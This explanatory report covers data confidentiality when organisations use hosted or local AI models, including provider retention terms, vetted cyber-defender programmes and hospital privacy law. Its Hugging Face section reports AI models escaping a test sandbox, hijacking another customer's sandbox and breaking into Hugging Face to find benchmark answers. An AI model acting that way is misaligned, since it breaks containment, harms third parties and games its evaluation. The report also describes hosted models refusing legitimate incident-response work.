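# Data confidentiality and the use of local AI models in sensitive work

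## What happens to data sent to an AI model

Data confidentiality in the use of AI models concerns who can read the text people give a model and the text it returns. It matters most to organisations that hold other people's secrets, such as hospitals, courts, law firms and intelligence agencies. The strongest models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and customers normally reach the model over a network. Using a closed model usually means sending text to somebody else's computer. The main alternative is a local model, which runs on machines the organisation controls. Local models mostly use open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify.

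Whether an organisation needs a local model depends partly on what happens to documents it sends to an external model. Providers, the companies that develop models or serve them to customers, publish a good deal about this, but they spread it across developer documentation, help articles and lists of subcontractors.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into a drafting tool and asks for a list of risky clauses. Her firm built the tool on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The agreement and her request make up the prompt.

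The prompt is encrypted when it leaves the user's computer. OpenAI encrypts traffic between its customers and itself, and between itself and its service providers, so someone who intercepts the traffic can't read it. But for requests to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters internet traffic, decrypts the prompt on OpenAI's behalf. Cloudflare's machines therefore hold the prompt in readable form while they pass it on. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's account of its own system for private AI processing, treats machines that decrypt traffic as a weak point because it is very hard to work out what they may do with user data while an engineer is debugging them.

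The text then goes to the server that does the inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The text has to be readable there. A method exists for computing on data that stays encrypted, but according to *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, it was still too slow for AI models at cloud scale. While the server works on the request, any software with enough privileges on it can read the agreement, and so can an administrator who can get into the machine. That administrator may not work for OpenAI. OpenAI's June 2026 list of subcontractors has six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras.

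The server then keeps some of its intermediate results in a cache. A model turns each piece of a prompt into numbers, which the server can reuse to save time if the lawyer asks a second question about the same agreement. OpenAI may hold these numbers, encrypted, on the machine's local storage for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a cache that Anthropic keeps only in memory and deletes promptly after it expires. Google's Gemini models also cache inputs and outputs in memory by default, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*. The intermediate numbers are derived from the text, so a careful security officer would count them as a copy of it.

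How long OpenAI keeps the tool's other data depends on which function the tool calls. The Responses API, one of the functions for generating answers, keeps the exchange for at least 30 days by default. Uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the firm. OpenAI lets authorised employees see stored API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. Specialised contractors also have access, according to wording captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Anthropic's retention periods also vary. It keeps batches of requests for 29 days, and session transcripts that its Compliance API covers from apps such as Claude Code for six years by default. The drafting tool probably also keeps its own history, which OpenAI's deletion deadlines don't cover.

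OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs to catch customers who break its rules. These may contain the prompt, the response and the results of safety classifiers, the automated systems that flag or block harmful content. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's developer documentation as of November 2026, the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, which have a 30-day retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts that rule with OpenAI's zero-retention offer. Anthropic's June help article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, promises API customers only that data will be deleted within 30 days. It adds that if a classifier flags an exchange, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to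 seven. A merger agreement will rarely be flagged, but a malware sample or a toxicologist's notes might well be, and the people who handle such material often have the strictest duties of secrecy.

Providers publish the least information about backups. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its systems after 30 days, and Anthropic clears a deleted conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days, but neither commitment gives a separate figure for backup copies. Legal requirements also override both deadlines. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes how, after The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had already deleted.

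If OpenAI's models flag the agreement as a breach of policy, OpenAI may share samples of it with subcontractors that help moderate content, including TaskUs, which works from the Philippines, and Accenture. Snowflake, a data warehousing company, also processes API data unless the customer has a special retention agreement. By accepting the data processing terms, the customer gives OpenAI general authorisation in advance to use any subcontractor on its list, and OpenAI notifies the customer when the list changes. If the tool lets the model call an outside service, that service applies its own retention rules.

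The list of risky clauses travels back by the same route, and logs that hold the question can hold the answer too.

### Four promises

Providers make four different promises about this path, and customers easily take one for another.

1. No training: the provider does not use the text to improve its models.
2. No storage: the provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has processed the request. The usual contract term for this is zero data retention, or ZDR.
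3. No human review: nobody at the provider or its contractors looks at the text.
4. No technical ability to read it: nobody at the provider could look, even if a manager or a court told them to.

If a lawyer sends an agreement through OpenAI's API on the default terms, OpenAI does not train on it. The company has not trained on API data without the customer's consent since March 2023. But its server processes the agreement in readable form, OpenAI keeps the text in a log for up to 30 days, and an authorised employee may open that log to investigate abuse. None of this breaks OpenAI's promise, which covers only training.

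Galois' *Privacy vs Power*, an intern's account of a coding project for a government contractor, objects to hosted models because the host can read and store whatever the customer sends, and because most services train on it. The large providers' standard terms for business customers resolve the training objection, but the host can still read and store the data, which is reason enough not to send them classified information. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, for example, rules out training without permission but describes cases in which Google retains data for a limited time unless the customer takes specific steps. For certain advanced models, authorised Google Cloud employees may also assess prompts that its systems have flagged.

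A provider can also store content without having people review it. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, it may store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. ZDR is the strictest of its contract terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) combines no storage, no review by staff and no training unless the customer opts in. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and its 24-hour cache can still operate. Anthropic may also keep flagged text for up to two years under ZDR. Still, according to OpenAI, the order in the New York Times case did not affect ZDR customers because the company had never had their data. A promise not to train on their data would not have protected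 them from the order.

Unlike the fourth promise, the others are about conduct, so a customer has to trust the provider, its staff and its subcontractors to keep them. The provider can also revise them. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for particular models, with written notice. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that the company's software may still be able to read text that employees cannot, because it has to decrypt the text to scan it. Encryption keys that the customer manages protect stored copies, but the model needs decrypted text while it works. Apple's design aims at the fourth promise, with guarantees that the technology enforces and no privileged access for Apple's staff. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali likewise argues that technical measures give stronger and more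 auditable guarantees than policy alone.

### Who controls the machine

An organisation that finds these promises too weak can change where the model runs. The options below go from least to most control over the machine.

1. With a public API, the customer sends requests over a network to machines that the provider runs or rents and that serve many customers. The whole path above applies, less whatever the contract removes.
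2. In a private cloud, a cloud company reserves machines for one customer or one class of customers, under agreed isolation terms. The model usually remains closed, and the cloud company may take the developer's place as the party that processes the data.
3. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a machine whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. The machine can stand in a stranger's data centre, because the customer relies on the hardware and on attestation, a signed statement from it about which software the enclave is running.
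4. With licensed closed weights on-premises, the developer lets the customer run a closed model on machines that the customer owns or controls, at its own site. Prompts need not leave the building, though the developer still decides who may have the model and on what terms.
5. With open weights on-premises, the organisation downloads published weights and runs them on its own hardware. No provider stands in the path, so every log, cache and backup belongs to the organisation, and so does the job of securing them.
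6. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, and either kind of on-premises model can sit behind one. People then carry documents and updates in by hand, and a faulty or hostile program inside has no network over which to send anything out.

### Other reasons to run a model locally

Confidentiality is the easiest motive to defend in public, which is a good reason to check for others behind it. There are four.

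A hosted model or its safety classifiers may refuse legitimate work, and a provider may suspend a customer whose prompts are repeatedly flagged. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can modify it and choose which filters to run, if any.

Cost also matters, and it depends heavily on volume. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, estimate costs for a mid-sized hospital that sends 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day. At the prices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the hospital would pay about $900,000 a year, compared with $150,000 for a server that can handle the load (their introduction puts the yearly cloud cost at $1,500,000 instead). The comparison leaves out electricity and staff, and it assumes the server is busy. At a tenth of the traffic, the cloud bill drops to $90,000 a year, and the server takes twenty months to pay for itself. Poor output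 can also cancel the saving. The Galois team found that supervising its local models, which were small ones available when GPT-5 was new, took at least as long as writing the code by hand. A much larger open model, DeepSeek R1, would have needed at least five graphics cards at $10,000 or more each.

Some organisations fear losing access to models hosted by a provider. Providers retire products, as OpenAI did with its Videos API on September 24, 2026, and change their terms of use. A model whose weights are stored on an organisation's own disk keeps working after such changes.

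Control over versions is a related but separate reason to run a model locally. An organisation that has tested one version of a model for a task may want to use exactly that version next year, or may want to adapt it. Zhang and colleagues describe a hospital that runs four services, from patient triage to record writing, on one shared model with a small add-on trained for each service.

Asking whether a perfect enclave would satisfy the customer separates these motives from confidentiality. The enclave would settle the worry about who reads the documents, but the model would still refuse the same requests, and the provider would still set the price and decide how long to offer the model.

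### How much AI runs on-premises

Good figures are scarce. Zhang and colleagues, citing the market research firm IDC, put the on-premises share of global spending on AI infrastructure at 15.9% in the second quarter of 2025. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) reports that cloud and shared environments took 84.1% of a total of $82.0 billion. The 15.9% is the remainder, about $13 billion, which the announcement does not label "on-premises".

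Zhang and colleagues treat the figure as part of a trend towards local deployment, but the share fell in the following quarter. *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026) puts cloud and shared deployments at over 86% of spending, which leaves under 14%, or at most about $12 billion, for other deployments. IDC has not published a newer split in this series of announcements. *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (IDC, 2026) and *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (IDC, 2026) report totals of $89.9 billion and $89.7 billion but don't break them down by deployment type.

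Even the remainder is only a rough measure of confidential local use. It counts spending on servers and storage, including hardware for training, by buyers with any of the motives above. It also barely reflects small users, because a hospital's $150,000 server is tiny next to the purchases of the large cloud companies. Many organisations could be running local models without noticeably changing the percentage.

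## Security teams and evidence from break-ins

Incident responders work out what an intruder did inside a computer system and how to remove them. They handle several kinds of secret at once, usually in a hurry, and a language model can save them days of reading. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models and datasets, moved this work onto its own machines during a break-in. Its published account shows that confidentiality played little part in that decision.

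### What responders give a model

Most of the evidence from a break-in is logs, which record commands, logins and network connections. Responders also have the files the intruder left behind, stolen credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens), and any customer data the intruder reached. A single log can contain all of these, because it may record both what the intruder typed and what the system sent back.

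Stolen credentials are the most urgent problem. A token in a log keeps working until somebody rotates it, which means replacing it and disabling the old one. The intruder at Hugging Face took credentials for the company's private network, code repositories, messaging platform and several public clouds, according to OpenAI's technical report. Three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face had rotated the credentials it knew about but had only begun a wider rotation. Any logs shared in that period might have contained working credentials.

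Malicious files and recorded commands show how the intruder got in, so they can also help someone else get in. Even after one organisation fixes its own system, others running the same software stay exposed until its maker issues a fix. The Hugging Face intruder had earlier exploited unknown flaws in a widely used program for storing software packages. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight catalogued flaws in the release notes for the repaired version.

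Logs are legal evidence too. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability. The *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists legal discovery among the unresolved issues. In discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents, including conversations stored by a provider. Those conversations may include the responders' early, mistaken guesses about who was at fault.

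Customer data is hard to remove from the evidence because responders often don't yet know where it is. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets and some records tied to search queries. A team that sends its logs out before finishing this check could cause a second leak while investigating the first.

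### The Hugging Face case

The intruder entered through Hugging Face's system for processing uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company already used a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it catch the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then ran AI agents over the full log of the intruder's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the order of events, extracted traces that could help recognise the intruder elsewhere, mapped the credentials it had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

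Hugging Face first tried to do this with unnamed leading models behind commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure.

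Hugging Face says it did in hours what would usually take days. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives a more modest figure in *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, its write-up of a panel on the incident. It reports that rebuilding timelines took about a day, where it once took three or four. Neither figure compares GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that did not refuse the work. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so such a model might have done better, but GLM-5.2 was evidently good enough. Rob T. Lee of SANS told the panel that older forensic methods are like an ordinary bicycle and AI-assisted ones like an electric bicycle. Responders could also have managed without any model.

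Hugging Face did not yet know what had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, with their refusals turned down and the usual production filters off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

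OpenAI took some days to make the connection. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to some files, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of the credentials.

A team that doesn't know who attacked it can't be sure that its suppliers are uninvolved, which is another reason to analyze evidence locally. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with hosted models, and the attack was later attributed to the models of OpenAI, which sells hosted models. If OpenAI was one of the providers it tried, Hugging Face was sending evidence to the company responsible, and neither of them knew. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

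Hugging Face published its follow-up timeline on July 27, according to the security software company Elastic. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into some 6,280 clusters, over four and a half days from July 9 to July 13. Much of the evidence came from a cloud sandbox belonging to another company's customer. The models had taken over the sandbox and used it as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Most of the models' malicious code was encrypted and split into pieces, according to the summary quoted by Schneier. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with open-weight models, chiefly GLM-5.2.

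### Refusals or confidentiality

Refusals forced Hugging Face to switch from a commercial API to GLM-5.2. The company called it a "second benefit" that the attacker data, including credentials, stayed in its environment. Delangue also emphasized control, telling Fortune (2026) that defenders responding to an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or a provider that flags their account, and that open models let a team work without asking permission. His company hosts open models and gains when people use them, but the order of events supports his explanation, because a team mainly concerned with secrecy would not have started with a commercial API.

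Those first attempts also weaken the confidentiality benefit, because a request has already left the company's systems by the time a provider's filter blocks it. Providers also tend to keep flagged text longest. Hugging Face's assurance therefore covers the analysis on GLM-5.2 but not the blocked requests before it. In its disclosure, the company did not mention whether it had removed the credentials from those requests or what retention terms applied to them.

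Hugging Face would almost certainly have accepted a hosted model that didn't refuse, since it tried to use a hosted model and by July 21 had joined an OpenAI programme that relaxes refusals for approved defenders.

In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics, counts privacy among the biggest reasons to use a local model. She also mentions the cost of processing large volumes of data, and the content restrictions and rate limits that providers design for average users. She thinks responders should choose a model to suit each job rather than use only local ones. But a firm called in after a break-in at a hospital or a defence contractor may have no right to send the evidence to a provider, however helpful the provider's model is.

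Using a local model would have kept Hugging Face's evidence private, but the model could still have refused to read it. Some refusals come from filters that the provider runs around the model, while others come from training and stay in the weights wherever the model runs.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much filters and a model's own training can each matter. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters relaxed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Most of these requests involved building attacks, so the figures don't show how often the models would refuse to read logs, and OpenAI recommends Sol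 with relaxed filters for incident response. Even so, a team that licensed a closed model for its own servers could avoid the provider's filters and find that the model still refused its hardest requests. With open weights, the team could choose or retrain a model that does the work.

### Vetted access for defenders

Providers can reasonably answer Hugging Face's complaint by checking who is asking and relaxing refusals for people who pass, since they can't tell a responder from an attacker by reading malicious code. OpenAI launched its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and expanded it under the name Daybreak in August, less than a month after the incident became public. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported at the time that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

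In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also set out plans to expand the company's programme, after months in which only a small group of organisations had access to its strongest model. The company's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October. The table gives the terms in late November and early December 2026.

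| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting of vulnerabilities | None given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing, exploit development | None given |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting of vulnerabilities | Two days |
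| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Attack testing of systems such as power grids | None |

Most incident responders need only Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. OpenAI and Anthropic both verify the applicant's identity and ask about their security work. Individuals applying to OpenAI need a paid plan and a physical security key. Organisations applying for Defense Access must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys on December 15.

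Anthropic may turn down or limit some of the applicants with the most sensitive evidence. In October, it said it was more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

Two days is quick for a vetting process, but it is a long wait during a break-in. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, and rebuilding the timeline took about one. Anthropic's target for vetting was still seven business days in October. A team can avoid the wait by applying in advance, so the delay is only a reason not to rely on vetted access without preparing for it.

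The data terms are a bigger obstacle. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. Customers with zero retention who want to use GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for detecting misuse across several requests. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, but organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models can keep zero retention for internal work. Anthropic also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, which is why it restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. Under the default terms, somebody at Anthropic may therefore read some of a responder's evidence.

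These terms used to be stricter. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations on zero data retention. The same month, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI's more permissive models might come with limits for these organisations. Anthropic now plans to let eligible organisations keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control, but this was not yet generally available in early December.

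Many victims of break-ins hire a specialist firm, but both programmes cover only an organisation's internal work by default. Anthropic asks such a firm to apply separately for each service it offers, and aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI bars client work under ordinary Daybreak access and has a partner programme for it instead. According to Axios, companies such as CrowdStrike and IBM can use the models in work for customers.

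Both companies also warn that some requests will still be blocked after approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so a responder who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, argued on the SANS Institute's website that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

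That is right for the most serious break-ins, but vetted access still addresses most of Hugging Face's complaint. If a team may lawfully share its evidence outside the organization, it makes sense to arrange vetted access to a strong hosted model and keep a local one as a backup. If it can't share the evidence, it has to use the local model.

### Preparing before a break-in

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compares this to an incident-response retainer, a contract that secures outside help before a company needs it.

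1. Choose a model and vet it. Cyber Security News suggests starting with the tools analysts actually use, including any that nobody formally approved, and testing them on real malicious code, because a cleaned-up sample may not trigger a refusal. The team should then download the weights of the local model it has chosen and keep that exact version. If it also wants a hosted model, it should apply for vetted access now, and an administrator should switch the access on for the right people. Neither company's approval does that automatically on most of its business products.

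2. Reserve the hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Grid the Grey's *First Look*. At one byte per parameter the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, which means several graphics cards or a smaller model. The machines should sit apart from the network that an intruder might control. Hugging Face ended up rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure, and a model running on a compromised server would show the intruder everything the responders knew.

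3. Agree on how to handle secrets. Somebody has to decide who may load evidence, where the model's logs go and when to delete them. Responders should rotate credentials before analysing them where they can. They can also replace each secret with a consistent label, which lets the model follow a stolen token through the logs without seeing its value. Stripping out every string that looks like a key would be a mistake, since the model may need some of them to decipher encrypted files. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends blocking outgoing connections by default for high-risk AI agents, such as those that run code or hold credentials. The responders' own analysis agents belong in that group, because a local model connected to the internet can still leak.

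4. Try it on old logs. The best test is an incident the team has already solved, so that it can check the answers. It should include misleading material. Hugging Face's responders had to deal with long passages of the attacking agents' own commentary, and with benchmark code that they could not distinguish from rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence).

5. Rehearse with the people who will be on duty. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests an exercise in which the hosted model refuses halfway through the investigation. At least one person should already have used the local model under pressure.

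A trial run can show that the model refuses to analyse a sample, reports an event that never happened, or takes longer than analysts working by hand. A search of its logs afterwards may turn up live passwords. Other failures are easier to miss. The reserved graphics cards may have gone to another project, the only person who can start the model may be on holiday, or the provider may have approved an account that the responders don't use. The preparation has failed if, during a real incident, analysts start pasting logs into whichever chatbot will accept them.

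## Hospitals and patient records

A hospital usually has more time to choose a model than a team dealing with a break-in, but more law applies to its data. Patient notes can sometimes legally go to an outside model, though many researchers assume they can't. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, write that clinical documentation "cannot leave the institution". They later say that cloud processing depends on institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance, which is much closer to the law.

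### What the law requires

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals and insurers handle patient records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, says a hospital may use any kind of cloud service, public or private, if it signs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the provider. This contract sets out what the provider may do with the records and requires it to protect them. The hospital must also analyse the risks of the particular service. The provider is directly liable if it misuses the records or fails to secure them.

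The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.504* (2018) requires a provider's subcontractors that handle patient records to accept the same restrictions as the provider. Encryption doesn't remove the need for an agreement. Mintz (2016), a law firm, quotes HHS guidance that a cloud provider remains a business associate even without a key to the data.

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that the director of HHS's civil rights office wants hospitals to apply HIPAA's security rule to AI as they would to any other technology. Her office named patient data reaching an AI tool without a business associate agreement (BAA) as a key risk. HHS plans to amend the security rule, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the final version is expected in July 2027, fourteen months later than previously planned.

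Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as those for medical care and scientific research. A model provider will normally be a processor, meaning a company that handles data on the hospital's behalf, and the hospital needs a contract with it. Sending the data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal ground. This can be an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough, or standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved in advance. In practice, then, the GDPR allows hospitals to use an outside provider's model if they meet these conditions. Germany's data protection authorities also treat language models as lawful under certain conditions in the DSK's guide to using them, *Künstliche Intelligenz und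 Datenschutz* (2024).

Germany has some of the stricter national rules. Section 203 of its Criminal Code makes it a crime for doctors to reveal patients' secrets. Doctors may share them with "other participating persons" who help with their work, but only as far as that help requires. This exception does not cover everyone in a hospital, and *Datenschutzproblematik in der Patientenfürsprache* (Sbrzesny, 2026), a presentation from the office of the federal patient commissioner, notes that patient advocates may not qualify. A model provider under contract is more likely to qualify, because it works for the hospital. But if the model could do the job without patients' names, the hospital would probably struggle to justify sending them. BvD (2022), an association of data protection officers, considers who must check the foreign law when a provider is abroad and what counts as comparable protection.

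Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code adds rules for health data in the cloud. BVMed, the medical technology association, lists four duties:

1. The cloud service must have a C5 Type 2 attestation, an auditor's report on whether its security controls worked over a period of time.
2. The data must stay in permitted regions, which are Germany, the rest of the European Economic Area and countries with an adequacy decision.
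3. The body that processes the data must have an establishment in Germany.
4. Appropriate security measures must be in place.

The law firm Covington & Burling points out that standard contractual clauses are not enough here, although the GDPR accepts them. heise online's *Consultants* reports one adviser's argument that Section 393 conflicts with the GDPR and therefore doesn't apply. A hospital that relied on this argument could have to defend it before the European Court of Justice. Hospital laws also differ between the German states.

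German law doesn't ban patient data from the cloud. The health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) says cloud systems have considerable advantages for health care, and it has made the C5 security standard mandatory for them. Some medical software already depends on outside processing. *Datenverarbeitung in Landeskrankenhausgesetzen* (2025), a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes programs that send patient data to the maker's servers or cloud to simulate a heart.

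### Where the bans come from

Many outright bans on hosted models come from contracts and local policy. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, attributes the common bar on these models to data use agreements and institutional policy. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, describe the same problem for health and social surveys. Agreements often prohibit sending individual records to an external cloud, even when they let researchers keep the data on their own machines. A researcher who has signed such an agreement has to follow it, but a hospital has more freedom with its own records because it can change its policy or negotiate a new contract.

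*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that removes identifying details from clinical notes, built and tested with 4,770 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. The identifiable text stayed in the hospital's secured research environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the team ran its models there. The hospital therefore trusted a cloud company with patient records but sent none of them to an outside model. University hospitals in Bonn and Japan have kept more control by running models on their own hardware.

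### What Anthropic's agreement covers

A BAA applies to particular products and settings, so a hospital can sign one and still send records through a service the agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic's terms, for example, set separate rules for "covered models", the company's name for the most capable models that fall under its 30-day retention rule. (The name is unrelated to HIPAA's term "covered entities", which includes hospitals.) Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six in late November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2.

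The table shows the main combinations in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* as of October. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, and Cowork is its agent for office work.

| Service | Retention | BAA applies | Covered models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API | Zero | Yes | No |
| Regular API | Standard | No | Yes |
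| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code and Cowork in local mode on an Enterprise plan, with HIPAA configuration | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code and Cowork on an Enterprise plan, without HIPAA configuration | Standard | No | Yes |
| Claude Code | Zero | Yes | No |

The risky rows are those where a covered model is available but the BAA doesn't apply. A doctor using one of these services would get a normal answer, with no sign in it that the hospital had just sent patient data without a BAA that covered it. Anthropic's BAA also doesn't cover Claude models bought through another company's cloud, so a hospital using Claude through Google or Amazon has to ask that company about coverage.

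According to an older help page, Anthropic offered the BAA only to API customers who qualified for zero data retention. Hospitals can now have a BAA with standard retention, which they normally need to use the best models, although Anthropic is temporarily exempting some eligible customers from this requirement. HIPAA lets an AI provider store records under a BAA, so a hospital that insists on zero retention may be limited to older models by its own policy.

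### Removing names before sending

A hospital can also remove whatever identifies the patient and send the rest. HIPAA allows two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers, including names, most dates and record numbers. Under Expert Determination, an expert assesses the risk that someone could work out who the patient is. HIPAA no longer restricts records that meet either standard.

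Software can remove identifying details. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. It marks eight kinds of text, including people's names, addresses, phone numbers, dates, account numbers and passwords. On a general benchmark of artificial text, it found 98% of the personal details (its recall), and 94% of what it marked was correct (its precision). Any details it misses stay in the text, and incorrect marks can remove words the doctor may need.

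Its recall fell to 79.5% on artificial medical and legal questions, before extra training on similar text. Burkin then tested it on hospital notes in which realistic false names and dates replaced the originals. He compared it with older tools and with his own tool, which combines fixed rules with a local language model. One version of his tool also uses a smaller model trained on clinical notes. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

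| Tool | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 33% / 59% | 29% / 96% |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained clinical model | 96% / 64% | 74% / 98% |
| deid, a rule-based tool from 2008 | 97% / 73% | 92% / 96% |
| Burkin's tool, with the clinical model | 99% / 54% | 95% / 96% |
| Burkin's tool, without it | 97% / 83% | 94% / 99% |

Privacy Filter's poor result is probably due partly to a difference in definitions. Safe Harbor covers an ordinary admission date, for example, whereas Privacy Filter looks for dates that identify a private person. But it must also have missed many names, because generated names that weren't labelled by type made up 44% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries, and the filter found only 29% of all identifiers. Burkin's own tool had an advantage because he had tuned it on other notes from the same collection and ran the others unmodified.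 Deid had an advantage on the nursing notes because its makers developed it on them.

Hellemans and colleagues got a better result from Privacy Filter on 300 real Dutch hospital notes, where it found 72.1% of the identifying text. They counted characters instead of whole identifiers, and they supplemented every tool with rules and names from the hospital's records. A small model trained on the hospital's own notes found 98.9%, about the same as each of the two doctors who had marked the notes independently. That model found only 87.0% on notes from a general practice, so a tool that works well in one department may not work in another.

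A redaction tool with high recall can still miss many identifiers. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports a recall of 88% for a tool tested on 1,381 notes from Stanford, which averaged 7.4 identifiers each, so the tool missed almost one per note. The number is higher in longer documents. Burkin's best recall on discharge summaries was 95%, but each summary had nearly 59 identifiers, so an average of 2.8 remained. Most of these won't identify a patient on their own, but one full name is enough to do so.

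Asking a model to check its own work may make the results worse. When Burkin had his language model review the identifiers it had found, the model wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real ones.

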